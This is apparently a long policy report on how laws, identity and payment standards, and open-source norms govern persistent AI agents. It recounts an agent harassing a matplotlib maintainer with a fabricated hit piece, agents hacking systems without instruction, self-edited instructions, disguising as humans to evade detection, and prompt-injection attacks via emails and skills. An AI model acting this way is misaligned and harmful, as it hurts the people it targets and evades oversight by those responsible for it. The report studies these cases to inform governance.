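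The notice also deals with changes after sale, which the EU AI Act handles awkwardly. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade devices already in use must prepare a plan, have experts assess it and seek comments before offering the upgrade. This requirement will cover a new version of the agent, but probably not what the agent writes in its own memory or learns from a skill. The notice also covers only preinstalled agents, so it leaves out an agent that somebody downloads to a laptop.

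China still has no national law devoted to AI. In April, articles in state media argued that the time was not right for one, because a comprehensive law would be too rigid for a fast-moving technology. By November the government was promising to speed up work on comprehensive legislation, according to *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026), a report by the business news site Caixin (财新网).

### The AI AGENT Act

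In the United States, the fullest proposal on consumer agents is a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. He released a draft for comment on 29 June, saying that agents must be "accountable to the people they serve" (Office of Sen. Mark R. Warner, *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market*, 2026). He introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

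The bill is partly about competition. It would let people appoint an agent to shop, post or manage accounts for them, and large online platforms would have to give that agent access on the same terms as its user. The draft defined these platforms as social media, e-commerce, personal finance or AI services with more than 50 million US users a month, according to FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents*. China's November notice instead encourages app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps.

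In return for access, an agent's provider would have duties like those of a trustee, which customers could not waive. Davis Wright Tremaine lists a ban on using customers' data for advertising, a duty to keep auditable records in real time and a duty to act as carefully as an ordinarily prudent person. These duties and the ban on self-dealing would together stop a shopping agent from favouring sellers that pay its developer.

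The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would keep a registry of providers and could remove those that broke the rules. Penalties might be counted per user. CyberScoop reports that under the June draft, FTC-approved independent bodies would vet providers, and each agent would carry a link to its human operator's identity. But the FTC could not stop platforms from dealing with unregistered providers.

The bill has a large gap in its coverage of agents people already use. It assumes that agents enter a platform through a separate interface and, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes, does not address agents that control the user's own browser, as Gemini Spark can. It also assumes that consumers get their agents from a provider, but someone can assemble an OpenClaw agent at home. The bill doesn't specify when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands an instruction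 or follows a planted one.

Warner's bill is more precise than Singapore's framework or China's Opinions, and it would have more force than either if it became law. It was still before the Senate commerce committee when Davis Wright Tremaine described it, and it will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

### The White House commitments

On 29 September, ten weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised to adopt "robust internal controls", have an independent auditor check whether they work, and set up a board committee to review the findings, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

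According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should monitor what models can do and how well they behave, and give the staff who oversee them enough authority to prevent unintended hacking. This addresses a weakness at OpenAI, which had missed early signals before its agents reached Hugging Face. An outside auditor might also find incidents that a company doesn't want to look for.

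Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but the White House announced no way of enforcing it. Phrases such as "robust internal controls" leave each company and its auditor to decide what is enough. Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with misuse, but did not mention the FTC, which could treat a broken public promise as deception.

The White House moved quickly by settling for voluntary commitments that cover only some of the parties involved in agents. They apply to the companies that build the most advanced models and, in Nvidia's case, the chips. They don't address the business that gives an agent its customer files, the developer of a carelessly written skill or the foundation behind OpenClaw. The commitments resemble an executive order that Trump had signed earlier in the year, which was also voluntary. It invited companies to give the government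 access to new models 30 days before release, according to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI* (2026).

According to their text, it may make sense to turn the commitments into law "over time". Duball reports that Trump still opposes federal legislation and that Congress is at an impasse. House Speaker Mike Johnson described an instance of the pacing problem when he said that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the ideas in an earlier House report on AI.

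### State laws

American states have passed more AI laws than Congress has, but Duball finds that the state laws concentrate on chatbots and automated decisions. Such laws can apply to an agent that talks to customers or ranks job applicants, but are less likely to cover one that deletes its owner's files or pesters a supplier.

California's SB 53 applies to the models inside agents. It requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum penalty as $1 million, far below the EU's maximum for model makers. The law applies however a model is used, so it covers a developer whose model runs in thousands of harnesses, but it places no duties on the people who deploy the agents.

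Another California law, AB 316, is more relevant to persistent agents. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The claimant must still prove the rest of the case, including that the defendant's conduct caused the loss. But the law is short, works without defining an agent, and applies to someone running an agent at home as well as to OpenAI.

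A class action in San Francisco may show how much such rules can do. The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of breaking California's computer fraud law through the Hugging Face intrusion and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball. A state court could rule on a runaway agent before any federal law on agents exists.

### Agents that act across borders

National rules have limited reach when the deployer, the server, the model company and the victim are in different countries. The most useful treaty already in force is the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime of 2001, which is open to countries outside Europe. Its members must outlaw unauthorised access to computers and help each other preserve and collect electronic evidence. If an agent in one member country broke into a computer in another, police in the second country could ask the first to preserve the agent's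 logs before the deployer erased them.

But the convention's hacking offence covers only intentional access, so it has the same gap as American and British law when an agent breaks in without anyone intending it to. China and Russia are not members. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a wider cybercrime treaty in 2024, but it takes effect only after 40 countries ratify it. The Council of Europe also has a treaty on AI, but that treaty lets each government choose how to deal with private companies.

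Non-binding norms cover more countries. UN members agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts online. This gives one government grounds to ask another to act against a server running harmful agents. The norm is much weaker before anyone has complained, because it applies only to what a state knows.

China is also promoting a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. China's legislature ratified the founding agreement on 6 November, making the country the first of 38 founding members to approve it, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that the organisation will concentrate on partnerships and on building capacity in developing countries. That could help governments with little expertise, but it would not stop an agent that is already emailing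 strangers.

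## Can technical standards and identity systems keep up?

Technical standards for connecting agents to other software have kept pace, but standards for showing who runs an agent or how safely it behaves are well behind. Unlike a law, a standard can work the same way in every country, but only if developers and deployers adopt it.

### What outsiders can learn about an agent

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the fullest public survey of agents, records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 products, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to pursue broad goals with little supervision, use tools that change things in the world and cope with vague instructions. It also had to be a general-purpose product that the public could use without programming skills. Either the agent or its developer had to be prominent, as shown, for example, by 10,000 online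 searches or a company valuation of at least $1 billion.

Developers published much more about what their agents could do than about safety. Eight of the 45 fields in the AI Agent Index covered safety, evaluation and social impact, and 135 of the 240 entries in those fields for the 30 agents were blank. Thirteen agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, but according to the Index's *Further Details*, developers disclosed safety tests of the agent itself for only four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Tests of the underlying model are a poor substitute, because an agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does.

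| What public documents showed | Agents (out of 30) |
|---|---|
| Support for the Model Context Protocol | 20 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Stable identifying details that websites can check | 7 |
| Results of the developer's own safety tests | 5 |
| Safety tests by an outside party | 3 |
| Cryptographic signatures on the agent's requests | 1 |

Staufer and colleagues gave the developers four weeks to correct their entries. Only 23% replied, and they gave substantive comments on just four of the 30 agents.

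A blank entry doesn't prove that a safeguard is missing, since a company may test its agent thoroughly and publish nothing. A listed safeguard may also not work, since the researchers did not test whether the stop buttons and other features worked as described. A developer's documents also can't show how a particular deployer has set up an agent or which accounts it can reach. The survey describes the market on 31 December 2025, before Google and Meta launched their personal agents, and does not cover OpenClaw.

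### How an agent ID would work

A shop or landlord dealing with an unfamiliar agent needs to know straight away who is behind it. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each running instance of an AI system an identifier, much as every aircraft has its own registration. The identifier would link to information that other people can look up, which could include the agent's safety certificates, its past incidents and whom to contact if it needs shutting down. Chan and colleagues thought IDs would be most useful for systems that move money or contact people.

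Suppose the caterer in Leeds had such an ID for the agent that orders its flour. An order on the wholesaler's website could then go through five steps:

1. **The agent shows its credential.** The harness attaches the agent's ID to the order and signs the message with a private key, a secret number that only the caterer's software holds.
2. **The website checks the signature.** It uses a matching public key, which anyone can look up. If someone has changed 20 bags to 200 along the way, the check fails.
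3. **The website identifies the deployer.** It looks up the ID in a registry, which confirms that the agent belongs to the catering firm and gives a contact.
4. **The website confirms permission.** The agent presents an access token, a temporary pass that the wholesaler's system issued when the caterer approved the agent. The token might allow orders of up to £100 until six o'clock that evening.
5. **The website logs the request.** If something goes wrong later, the caterer can revoke the token, or the registry can cancel the ID, and the website will refuse the agent's next order.

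Most of the necessary tools already exist. The first two steps can use an internet standard called HTTP Message Signatures, though ChatGPT Agent was the only one of the 30 surveyed agents to sign its requests this way. Its signature proves that a request came from OpenAI's product but does not identify the customer the agent is working for, so the third step still needs a registry or a similar service.

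For the fourth step, websites can use OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard that lets a person give a program limited access to an account without handing over the password. *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes several additions to the standard. One allows much more specific permissions. Another ties a token to its holder's private key, so a thief who copies the token can't use it.

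### What a valid ID proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key sent exactly this message. The registry shows that somebody has vouched for the link between the key and the catering firm. Neither proves that the caterer wanted the order. In the earlier example, a badly written skill made the agent buy almond flour and send the wholesaler a wedding guest list. The spending limit might have stopped the purchase, but the other checks would have passed. They would also have passed if a planted instruction in an email had caused the mistake. Mastercard acknowledges that payments, too, can be technically authorised without reflecting what the user intended.

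An ID also reveals little about the agent's current state. The ID would stay the same if the caterer installed a new skill or the agent rewrote its own notes. A registry could record which model and harness an agent uses, but for a self-hosted agent, that record would probably depend on what the deployer reports.

The website must also decide which credential issuers to trust. Joshi and colleagues point out that identity standards can establish who an agent is and whom it acts for, but not which authority a website should trust for a given action. For example, an agent might present a credential that identifies its user as a compliance officer, but the website can't rely on it if anyone can issue such credentials.

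Despite these gaps, the guests whose addresses leaked would know from an ID whom to complain to. The wholesaler's log would also serve as evidence, and the caterer could not erase it.

Many deployers avoid all this by giving the agent their own password. NIST calls this a common pattern and warns that it destroys accountability, because the website's records no longer show whether the agent or its owner acted. Other deployers give the agent a long-lived access key, which works for anyone who copies it and often sits unprotected in a text file or log. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens, but a hobbyist running OpenClaw at home is unlikely to read them.

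A company can give each of its own agents a separate account with narrow permissions, but an online shop can't do this for its customers' agents. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops ways to log in without passwords, is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but NIST describes the work as in its early phases. NIST also reports wide agreement that consumers will keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also the easy one.

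### Privacy and agents without an ID

A persistent agent may book its owner's medical appointments, pay their bills and answer their messages on a dating site. If it used the same ID on every website, the websites could combine their records into a detailed picture of its owner's life. A registry could reduce this risk by issuing a different ID for each website and revealing the owner's name only under defined conditions, such as a court order. But this would make it harder for websites to warn each other about a harmful agent. The registry would also attract hackers, and governments that wanted to watch people through their agents.

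These choices affect how useful a compulsory registry would be. Linking each agent to its operator's identity, as in the June draft of Senator Warner's bill, would help investigators but make it more important to limit who can see the link.

A website that meets an agent without an ID can block it, limit what it can do or treat it as a person. Blocking works only if the website can recognise the agent. Staufer and colleagues found that six of the 30 agents presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local internet connection. The developer of Browser Use, another product, advertised that it could get past bot detection. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its browser agent, Comet, did not identify itself. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant fetching something for a user works just like a human assistant.

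Agents that identify themselves can therefore be at a disadvantage, because websites may turn them away but admit agents that pass for people. Websites could offset this with incentives such as larger orders or fewer puzzles for identified agents, but a fraudster would still prefer to have no ID. Websites could respond by making every visitor prove that they are human, which would inconvenience everyone and deprive some people of their anonymity.

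NIST's identity project will mainly help companies keep track of their own agents. According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, it does not aim to manage access for outside agents from untrusted sources, although later versions might. It therefore won't yet help a landlord who receives a strange email from somebody else's agent.

### "Know Your Agent" and payments

Banks must verify their customers' identities, a duty known as "know your customer". Payment companies and their suppliers now talk about "Know Your Agent" checks, in which a business confirms who built an agent, whom it represents and what it may spend. The term covers various products and proposals, and no single test defines it.

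The American Banker opinion article *Banks need to be at the table* warns that the industry is building ways to accept agents' payments faster than ways to verify the agents. It compares this to the early years of online shopping, when companies rushed to accept card payments from buyers they could not see. Fraud cost the industry billions before security caught up through checks such as 3D Secure, in which the bank asks the buyer to confirm a purchase.

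Payment protocols for agents are designed to combine identity with proof of what the customer wanted. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, for example, uses signed records called mandates. A customer who won't be present for the purchase can sign one in advance with conditions such as a maximum price. The shop and the bank can later compare the purchase with the mandate. This is better evidence than a card number alone, but a vague mandate doesn't help much. For example, an instruction to buy "flour for the wedding" would cover both rice flour and almond flour.

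IXOPAY's *What the payments industry is telling us about trust in agentic commerce* counts half a dozen competing schemes, including Google's Universal Commerce Protocol, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol and Mastercard's Agent Pay. They differ in how much information reaches the shop, and a shop that supports one may lose sight of purchases made through another. IXOPAY also says that card issuers won't share the risk of fraud until they can verify an agent's identity and its user's intent within the transaction, so the risk falls on shops by default. The company sells a product meant to bridge these schemes, which gives it a reason to stress the confusion. However, an independent survey of 100 senior finance and risk staff at online retailers, the Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail*, found that many were preparing for agents but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance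 they needed.

On 22 September 2026, six banks (NatWest, Bank of America, Capital One, ING, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank) warned that shopping agents were advancing faster than industry standards and consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Their report described customers who worried that an agent would buy the wrong thing, overspend or lose their money to a scam, and who did not know whom to turn to if that happened.

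The banks were particularly concerned about agents that ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites. Muse's one-time card numbers reduce this danger, since a stolen number is of little use. The banks also warned that agents could steer people towards payment methods with weaker protection. That would harm customers and lose the banks business, so their warning is partly commercial.

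They plan to ask policymakers to require disclosure when an agent takes part in a transaction, more openness about how agents make decisions, and safeguards for customers' data. They also want the different systems to work together. Somebody still has to turn these principles into specifications, and Pizzolato (2026) reported in *Are banks falling behind on agentic commerce standards?* that payment companies and financial technology firms were already pressing ahead.

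Agents were still a small part of online shopping at the time. The British retailer John Lewis reported that searches from AI agents had risen from 0.3% to 2.5% of the total in a year. Standards bodies may therefore have time to act before most shoppers depend on agents, but little time if growth continues at that rate.

In April 2026, three US bank regulators, including the Federal Reserve, issued guidance on how banks should manage the risks of their models. Joshi and colleagues note that a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, though each bank remains responsible for governing whatever the guidance leaves out.

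### Why connection standards spread faster

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, in November 2024. Thirteen months later, 20 of the 30 agents in the index supported it. Six agents, all business products, supported A2A, which connects agents to each other.

MCP spread quickly because it saves work for each company that adopts it. Connecting 30 agents to 1,000 tools could take 30,000 separate connectors without a shared protocol, but only 1,030 implementations with one, because each agent and tool needs to support it only once. The benefit also grows as others join, and developers can see immediately whether a connection works.

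Safety standards have none of these advantages. A developer that limits what its agent can do ends up with a less capable product, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. Customers can't easily see the improvement either, because even an unsafe agent may run for months without a serious mistake. It is also easy to check whether a calendar has loaded, but experts disagree about what a safe agent is.

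An agent can follow a connection standard and still do harm. MCP makes it easier to give an agent more tools, which increases the damage a planted instruction can do. It also lets a tool's developer have the agent ask its user for more information, which NIST notes could be used to collect passwords. The protocol's specification warns against requesting sensitive information this way, but a dishonest developer can ignore the warning.

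Some security standards have spread because business customers ask for them. Staufer and colleagues found no documented compliance standard, such as ISO 27001 for information security, for only five of the 30 agents, but no AI safety framework for ten. The older standards mostly concern how a company protects its systems and data, so a developer can meet all of them and still sell an agent that makes mistakes such as emailing the wrong person.

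### The US standards initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, less than three months after OpenClaw's first version. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three lines of work: helping industry develop standards, supporting open protocols, and researching agent security and identity. *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes NIST's guidelines as voluntary and says they will inform industry-led standards.

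The work on identity began with NIST asking, in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), how AI agents differ from other software agents and what information is essential to identify one. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, was due to present the lessons on 10 November. The announcement of the talk still described the project to demonstrate agent identification as "planned".

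NIST's latest publication on the subject is a second blog post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), from 27 October. Eight months is not long for a standards agency to consult an industry and settle on principles, but Google and Meta both launched personal agents in that time.

NIST moved faster on the failures that had alarmed the AI companies in July. In October, it and two US security agencies, the NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises these companies to restrict agents' network access, state the limits of each task clearly, and build a way to shut down unwanted activity quickly. It also recommends notifying the government about incidents and sharing information publicly. The practices also cover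 near misses, which could reveal weaknesses before anyone is harmed.

These practices may also apply to deployers, but they fit personal agents less well. The three agencies define a control incident as a significant action that nobody instructed the agent to take, and they count prompt injection as an instruction. The definition therefore covers an agent that leaves a test environment on its own, but generally not one that empties an inbox by following instructions in a stranger's email. Prompt injection may be the greater worry for someone who lets an agent read their mail every half hour.

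### Private certification

Businesses that don't want to wait for official standards can use private ones, such as AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. It sets goals that an auditor can check, such as control B006, "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions". A certificate could help a hotel group choose between two AI hiring agents that it can't test itself. An insurer could also offer better terms to certified companies, which would reward developers for safeguards that customers can't see.

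Joshi and colleagues point out that AIUC-1, like NIST's general framework for managing AI risks, specifies what a company must achieve and leaves the method open. This lets developers adopt better methods as they appear. It also means that a company has to decide how the written requirements apply each time its agent acts.

Joshi and colleagues built a prototype to show how this could work. It intercepts every action before the agent can carry it out and identifies the actor, the requested action, and its target. A separate rules engine then permits or blocks the action, blocking anything that no rule covers. The language model has no part in the decision. Rules can also attach duties to a permission. For example, an agent may install software on condition that it notifies the head of security, and the system alerts someone if the notice doesn't arrive in time.

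In early measurements, each check took less than a hundredth of a second, so speed need not be an obstacle. The prototype does not yet verify credentials cryptographically, and someone still has to write the rules.

Like the EU AI Act, certification also struggles with agents that change, since a deployer can add a skill the day after an audit. Regular retesting would help with a hosted agent like Muse, but few OpenClaw deployers would pay for an audit of their own combination of model, skills and permissions. An auditor could certify OpenClaw's default settings, but deployers can change them.

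### Who writes the standards, and who adopts them

The people who write standards for agents mostly work for companies that build, sell or secure them. The OpenID Foundation (2026), a non-profit standards body that advised NIST, says its members' backgrounds include major technology companies, banks, security vendors and independent research. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from another industry group, came out in March, while NIST was still collecting comments. These groups know the systems well and can spare staff for months of meetings, but they also have an interest in standards that suit their own products. The wedding guests whose addresses leaked are not represented unless a regulator or consumer group speaks for them.

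A standard written by experts may still fail in practice. The OpenID Foundation told NIST that both users and agents expect detailed answers from identity systems that are still maturing. Many existing account systems let a website check only whether an agent may log in, not whether it may spend £40 on flour this afternoon.

Developers readily adopt a standard when they need it to connect to something, as with MCP. Early web crawlers obeyed robots.txt without needing to because their makers depended on websites' goodwill. Developers of shopping agents have less reason to maintain that goodwill, since many agents visit a shop only to complete one purchase. Business customers can insist on a certificate before they buy. Governments can refer to a standard in law or in their own contracts, as the EU plans to do with its AI Act. The act's voluntary code of practice suggests ways to identify agents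 but does not require them.

Payment companies may have the most leverage over self-hosted agents. If a card network required a signed request and a named owner for every purchase by an agent, anyone who wanted their OpenClaw agent to shop by card would have to comply or disguise it as a person. Email providers can filter spam and close accounts, but no company can require an ID from every agent that emails a stranger.

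## What social norms have formed, and who enforces them?

Social norms are shared expectations backed by approval or sanctions. The clearest ones for agents come from open-source software projects, where volunteers enforce them by closing submissions and banning accounts. Most projects with written rules on AI let people use it but want a person to understand and check the work. About half also want contributors to disclose that they used AI.

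Norms work on people partly because breaking one is embarrassing, but an agent feels no embarrassment, and its owner, who might, is often impossible to find. Agents can also act faster than a community can agree on a response.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a pull request (a proposed edit) to matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts with about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib required contributions to involve a person who understood the change.

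The agent looked up Shambaugh's past contributions, published a blog post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy, and linked to it from the closed pull request. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent also searched for his personal information and presented invented details as fact. In its second post, *Two Hours of War*, dated 11 February 2026, the agent put the time from submission to public attack at two hours.

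Each side thought the other had broken a rule. The agent argued in its posts that the rule was to judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. It claimed a speed gain of 36% and complained that Shambaugh had merged his own change, which gained only 25%.

Shambaugh had reserved the task to give a beginner some practice. He says that finding the possible improvement, measuring it and writing it up took longer than making the change himself would have, and he considered that effort wasted on an agent. He told the agent that a personal attack was the wrong response to a refusal, whatever the policy, and that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct. Such an attack would normally have led to an immediate ban, but he held back because the situation was new.

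The maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having, so they would have rejected the code on technical grounds anyway. The agent apologised, but the attack stayed online and the agent kept submitting changes to other projects. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw supported the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its blog.

The agent's operator came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement Shambaugh published, the operator called the agent a "social experiment" in contributing to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's data. It also switched between several companies' models, so no single company could see everything it did. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont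 ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it in advance, and said they had responded to the criticism only by telling the agent to act more professionally.

The agent's SOUL.md file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down when it was right. Other instructions were not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, but "everything else is fair game". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down had appeared. Although the agent had been instructed to behave decently, nothing in the harness stopped it from publishing.

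Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub, which continued day and night for 59 hours. The attack came eight hours into that period. No outsider has seen the agent's full logs, and the operator's statement can't be verified. An operator who ordered the attack would have broken an old norm against harassment, while one who wasn't watching would have broken a newer norm that people should monitor the agents they run.

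### Open-source projects write their rules down

By 23 February, matplotlib's policy banned people from posting AI-generated content through bots or agents. That day, a contributor to NuttX, an operating system for small devices, called a vote on adopting the policy almost word for word. Another contributor, Jehudi, objected that the ban was too strict because someone who struggles with English might reasonably use an agent to explain and submit human-written code.

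Projects often copy these rules from one another. NumPy's *AI Policy* is largely adapted from that of SciPy, another scientific library, and silx's *Policy on generative AI* follows NumPy's. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now lists agents "directly interacting with the project" as unacceptable, and the project's pull request form includes a question about whether the contributor used AI.

*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) has the largest count of such rules. It found 281 policies among the 2,000 most popular suitable projects on GitHub and 36 additional well-known projects and organisations.

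| What the policy does | Share of 281 policies |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code | 83.3% |
| Forbids AI in code | 14.9% |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 67.3% |
| Requires contributors to disclose AI use | 48.8% |
| Holds the human contributor accountable | 43.4% |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussions | 27.8% |

The search found an AI policy in only 245 of the 2,000 popular projects (12%), so contributors to most of them have to guess what is allowed. The rules are also new. Of 92 files devoted entirely to AI policy, 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half of the 92.

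The overall trend is not towards bans. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora, 2026), an earlier study with a smaller sample of 118 policies, found that 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions. Individual projects have moved in both directions. The study quotes a disclosure requirement from the search engine Meilisearch, but by 11 November the catalogue Open Source Says No quoted a Meilisearch rule against any AI-generated content from outsiders. NetBox, a network management tool, dropped its ban and wrote guidance for coding agents instead.

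Projects that welcome AI tools may still refuse unattended agents. Hora and colleagues found 26 cases of projects banning autonomous agents to keep out "AI slop" (low-quality AI output), and several of these bans name OpenClaw. The llama.cpp project, which makes software for running models at home, directly tells agents to stop and to edit their own memory so that they leave the project alone in future. This works only on agents that obey text written by strangers, the weakness that prompt injection exploits. As developers make agents more resistant to planted instructions, notices like this one could stop working.

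### Wikipedia, forums and other websites

Wikipedia's volunteer editors banned an agent that had been writing and adding to articles, including one on AI oversight. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* reports that the agent then wrote several blog posts complaining about the ban. In a defence similar to MJ Rathbun's, the agent argued that it had chosen the topics itself and cited verifiable sources.

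The moderators of Reddit's r/opensource barred AI projects in October. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that the accompanying rules also shut out solo maintainers and people who don't speak English.

Other websites block automated visitors, with or without a robots.txt file. Shambaugh's blog does. When the news site Ars Technica covered the attack on him, it published quotations that he had never written, and it later admitted that AI had generated them. Shambaugh suspects that a chatbot made them up after failing to open his page.

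There are also signs of norms among agents themselves. *MoltNet* (2026) studied Moltbook, a forum for agents, where posts in a machine-readable format had spread through some communities. Of the 60 communities that discussed these posts but were not dominated by them, 30 complained about them. This is weak evidence of norms, because complaining takes little effort and people direct many of the agents there. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) compared the OpenClaw ecosystem with a sociological checklist of what a lasting society needs and found "almost no active governance".

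### Four expectations and the arguments about them

| Expectation | Example of a written rule | Where people disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Disclose that AI is acting | NumPy rejects pull requests that don't state whether and how the contributor used AI | What to disclose, and where |
| Name a responsible person | Mastodon holds the human contributor solely responsible | Whether an anonymous account is enough |
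| Ask before acting in someone's name | NumPy requires a person to check the code and submit it | Whether AI may write a person's messages |
| Don't flood shared spaces | Kilo Code asks for no more than three open pull requests per person | Whether limits drive away good contributors |

Disclosing AI use has wide support, but projects differ on how to do it. RustPython asks contributors to name the AI tool in a line beginning "Assisted-by" and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that many coding agents add by default. Apache Kafka accepts either. The Linux kernel stopped requiring model names because its developers did not want to give companies free advertising. An agent that contributes to many projects can't satisfy them all with one notice.

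Contributors who disclose AI use also take a risk, since a maintainer may judge their work more harshly. The Deno project, which develops a program for running JavaScript, tries to address this by promising not to penalize AI use while rejecting pull requests suspected of hiding it. But most disclosure rules cover AI tools in general, so a truthful disclosure may not reveal whether a person read the code or an agent submitted it overnight.

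The expectation about consent protects both owners and the people their agents write to. Owners don't want an agent speaking for them without permission, as happened with the MoltMatch dating profile. Recipients want to know that someone meant what they are reading. Open-source rules mostly protect recipients. NumPy tells contributors not to let AI speak for them, except for translation or grammar, because developers who want to talk to a chatbot "can do so themselves". *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that fifteen maintainers who discussed AI at the EuroPython conference kept returning to the loss of human connection.

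Better code won't settle these arguments about AI contributions. The programmer Miguel de Icaza estimates that about 80% of the pull requests to his SwiftTerm project now involve AI. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions* (de Icaza, 2026), he says that the fixes have gone from plain wrong to roughly right within a year, but he still complains about people who paste his review comments into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. *You can contribute if you* (Robles and German, 2026) finds that projects' policies protect maintainers' attention and newcomers' chances to learn, as well as quality. Even a flawless patch from an agent can take up a maintainer's attention and a task that a newcomer could have learned from.

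### Do contributors and agents comply?

The best evidence on disclosure comes from pull requests that maintainers marked as AI slop. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 projects and found 1,786 of these pull requests. Only 13.9% of the contributors had disclosed AI use at the start, and another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked. These figures don't show how often contributors disclose in general, because those who do may be less likely to have their work marked as slop. The sample also mixes pull requests from unattended agents with those from people using AI tools, and about 42% of it comes from two projects.

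Tests of the agents themselves also found poor compliance. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), agents had to fix bugs while following each project's policies. They did worst on the rules about AI, complying only 15% of the time when they had to find the rules themselves. They often failed to disclose AI use even when given all the rules in one file.

Agents disclose much more often when the prompt is more direct. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested agents on 106 tasks from 49 projects. A general reminder, the exact wording of the rule or one round of feedback raised disclosure to between 77% and 97%, depending on the agent. Many owners haven't asked their agents to follow the norm, so a deployer could fix much of the problem by adding a line to AGENTS.md, and a developer could put that line in the harness for everyone.

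### Bans, closed submissions and reputation

Closing a submission is the most common sanction, and it is quick. In Raskin and colleagues' sample, 97.9% of the pull requests were closed without a merge, half of those within about six and a half hours. Maintainers closed about 90% of them, and bots or the submitters closed the rest. Maintainers gave no explanation in 439 cases, more than they gave any single reason. This saves time, but the contributor learns nothing about the norm. In 117 other cases, the maintainer's only reason was that the work looked AI-generated, which is hard on anyone who wrote it by hand. The Carpentries, which teaches coding and data skills, bars agents and gives its maintainers a standard reply to paste, a quick compromise between silence and a long explanation.

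Bans have limited effect. Most of the 1,074 accounts behind the 1,786 pull requests had only one in the sample, so banning them afterwards would have prevented little. The owner of a banned agent can also open another account. The Ghostty terminal project publishes a list of people who submit slop and invites other projects to use it. This helps those projects recognize a listed account, but not an owner who has switched to a new one.

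Reputation helps enforce norms on people who have one to lose. After Ars Technica published the false quotations, its readers knew whom to blame. The site withdrew the article, and the reporter apologised and took responsibility. Shambaugh contrasts this with the agent, which was untraceable and could be copied without limit, and he wants rules that tie agents to their operators. His own case is slightly more hopeful, because the operator came forward and the agent's GitHub account became inactive after Shambaugh asked for a shutdown. But the operator stayed anonymous and, as far as anyone knows, faced no other consequences.

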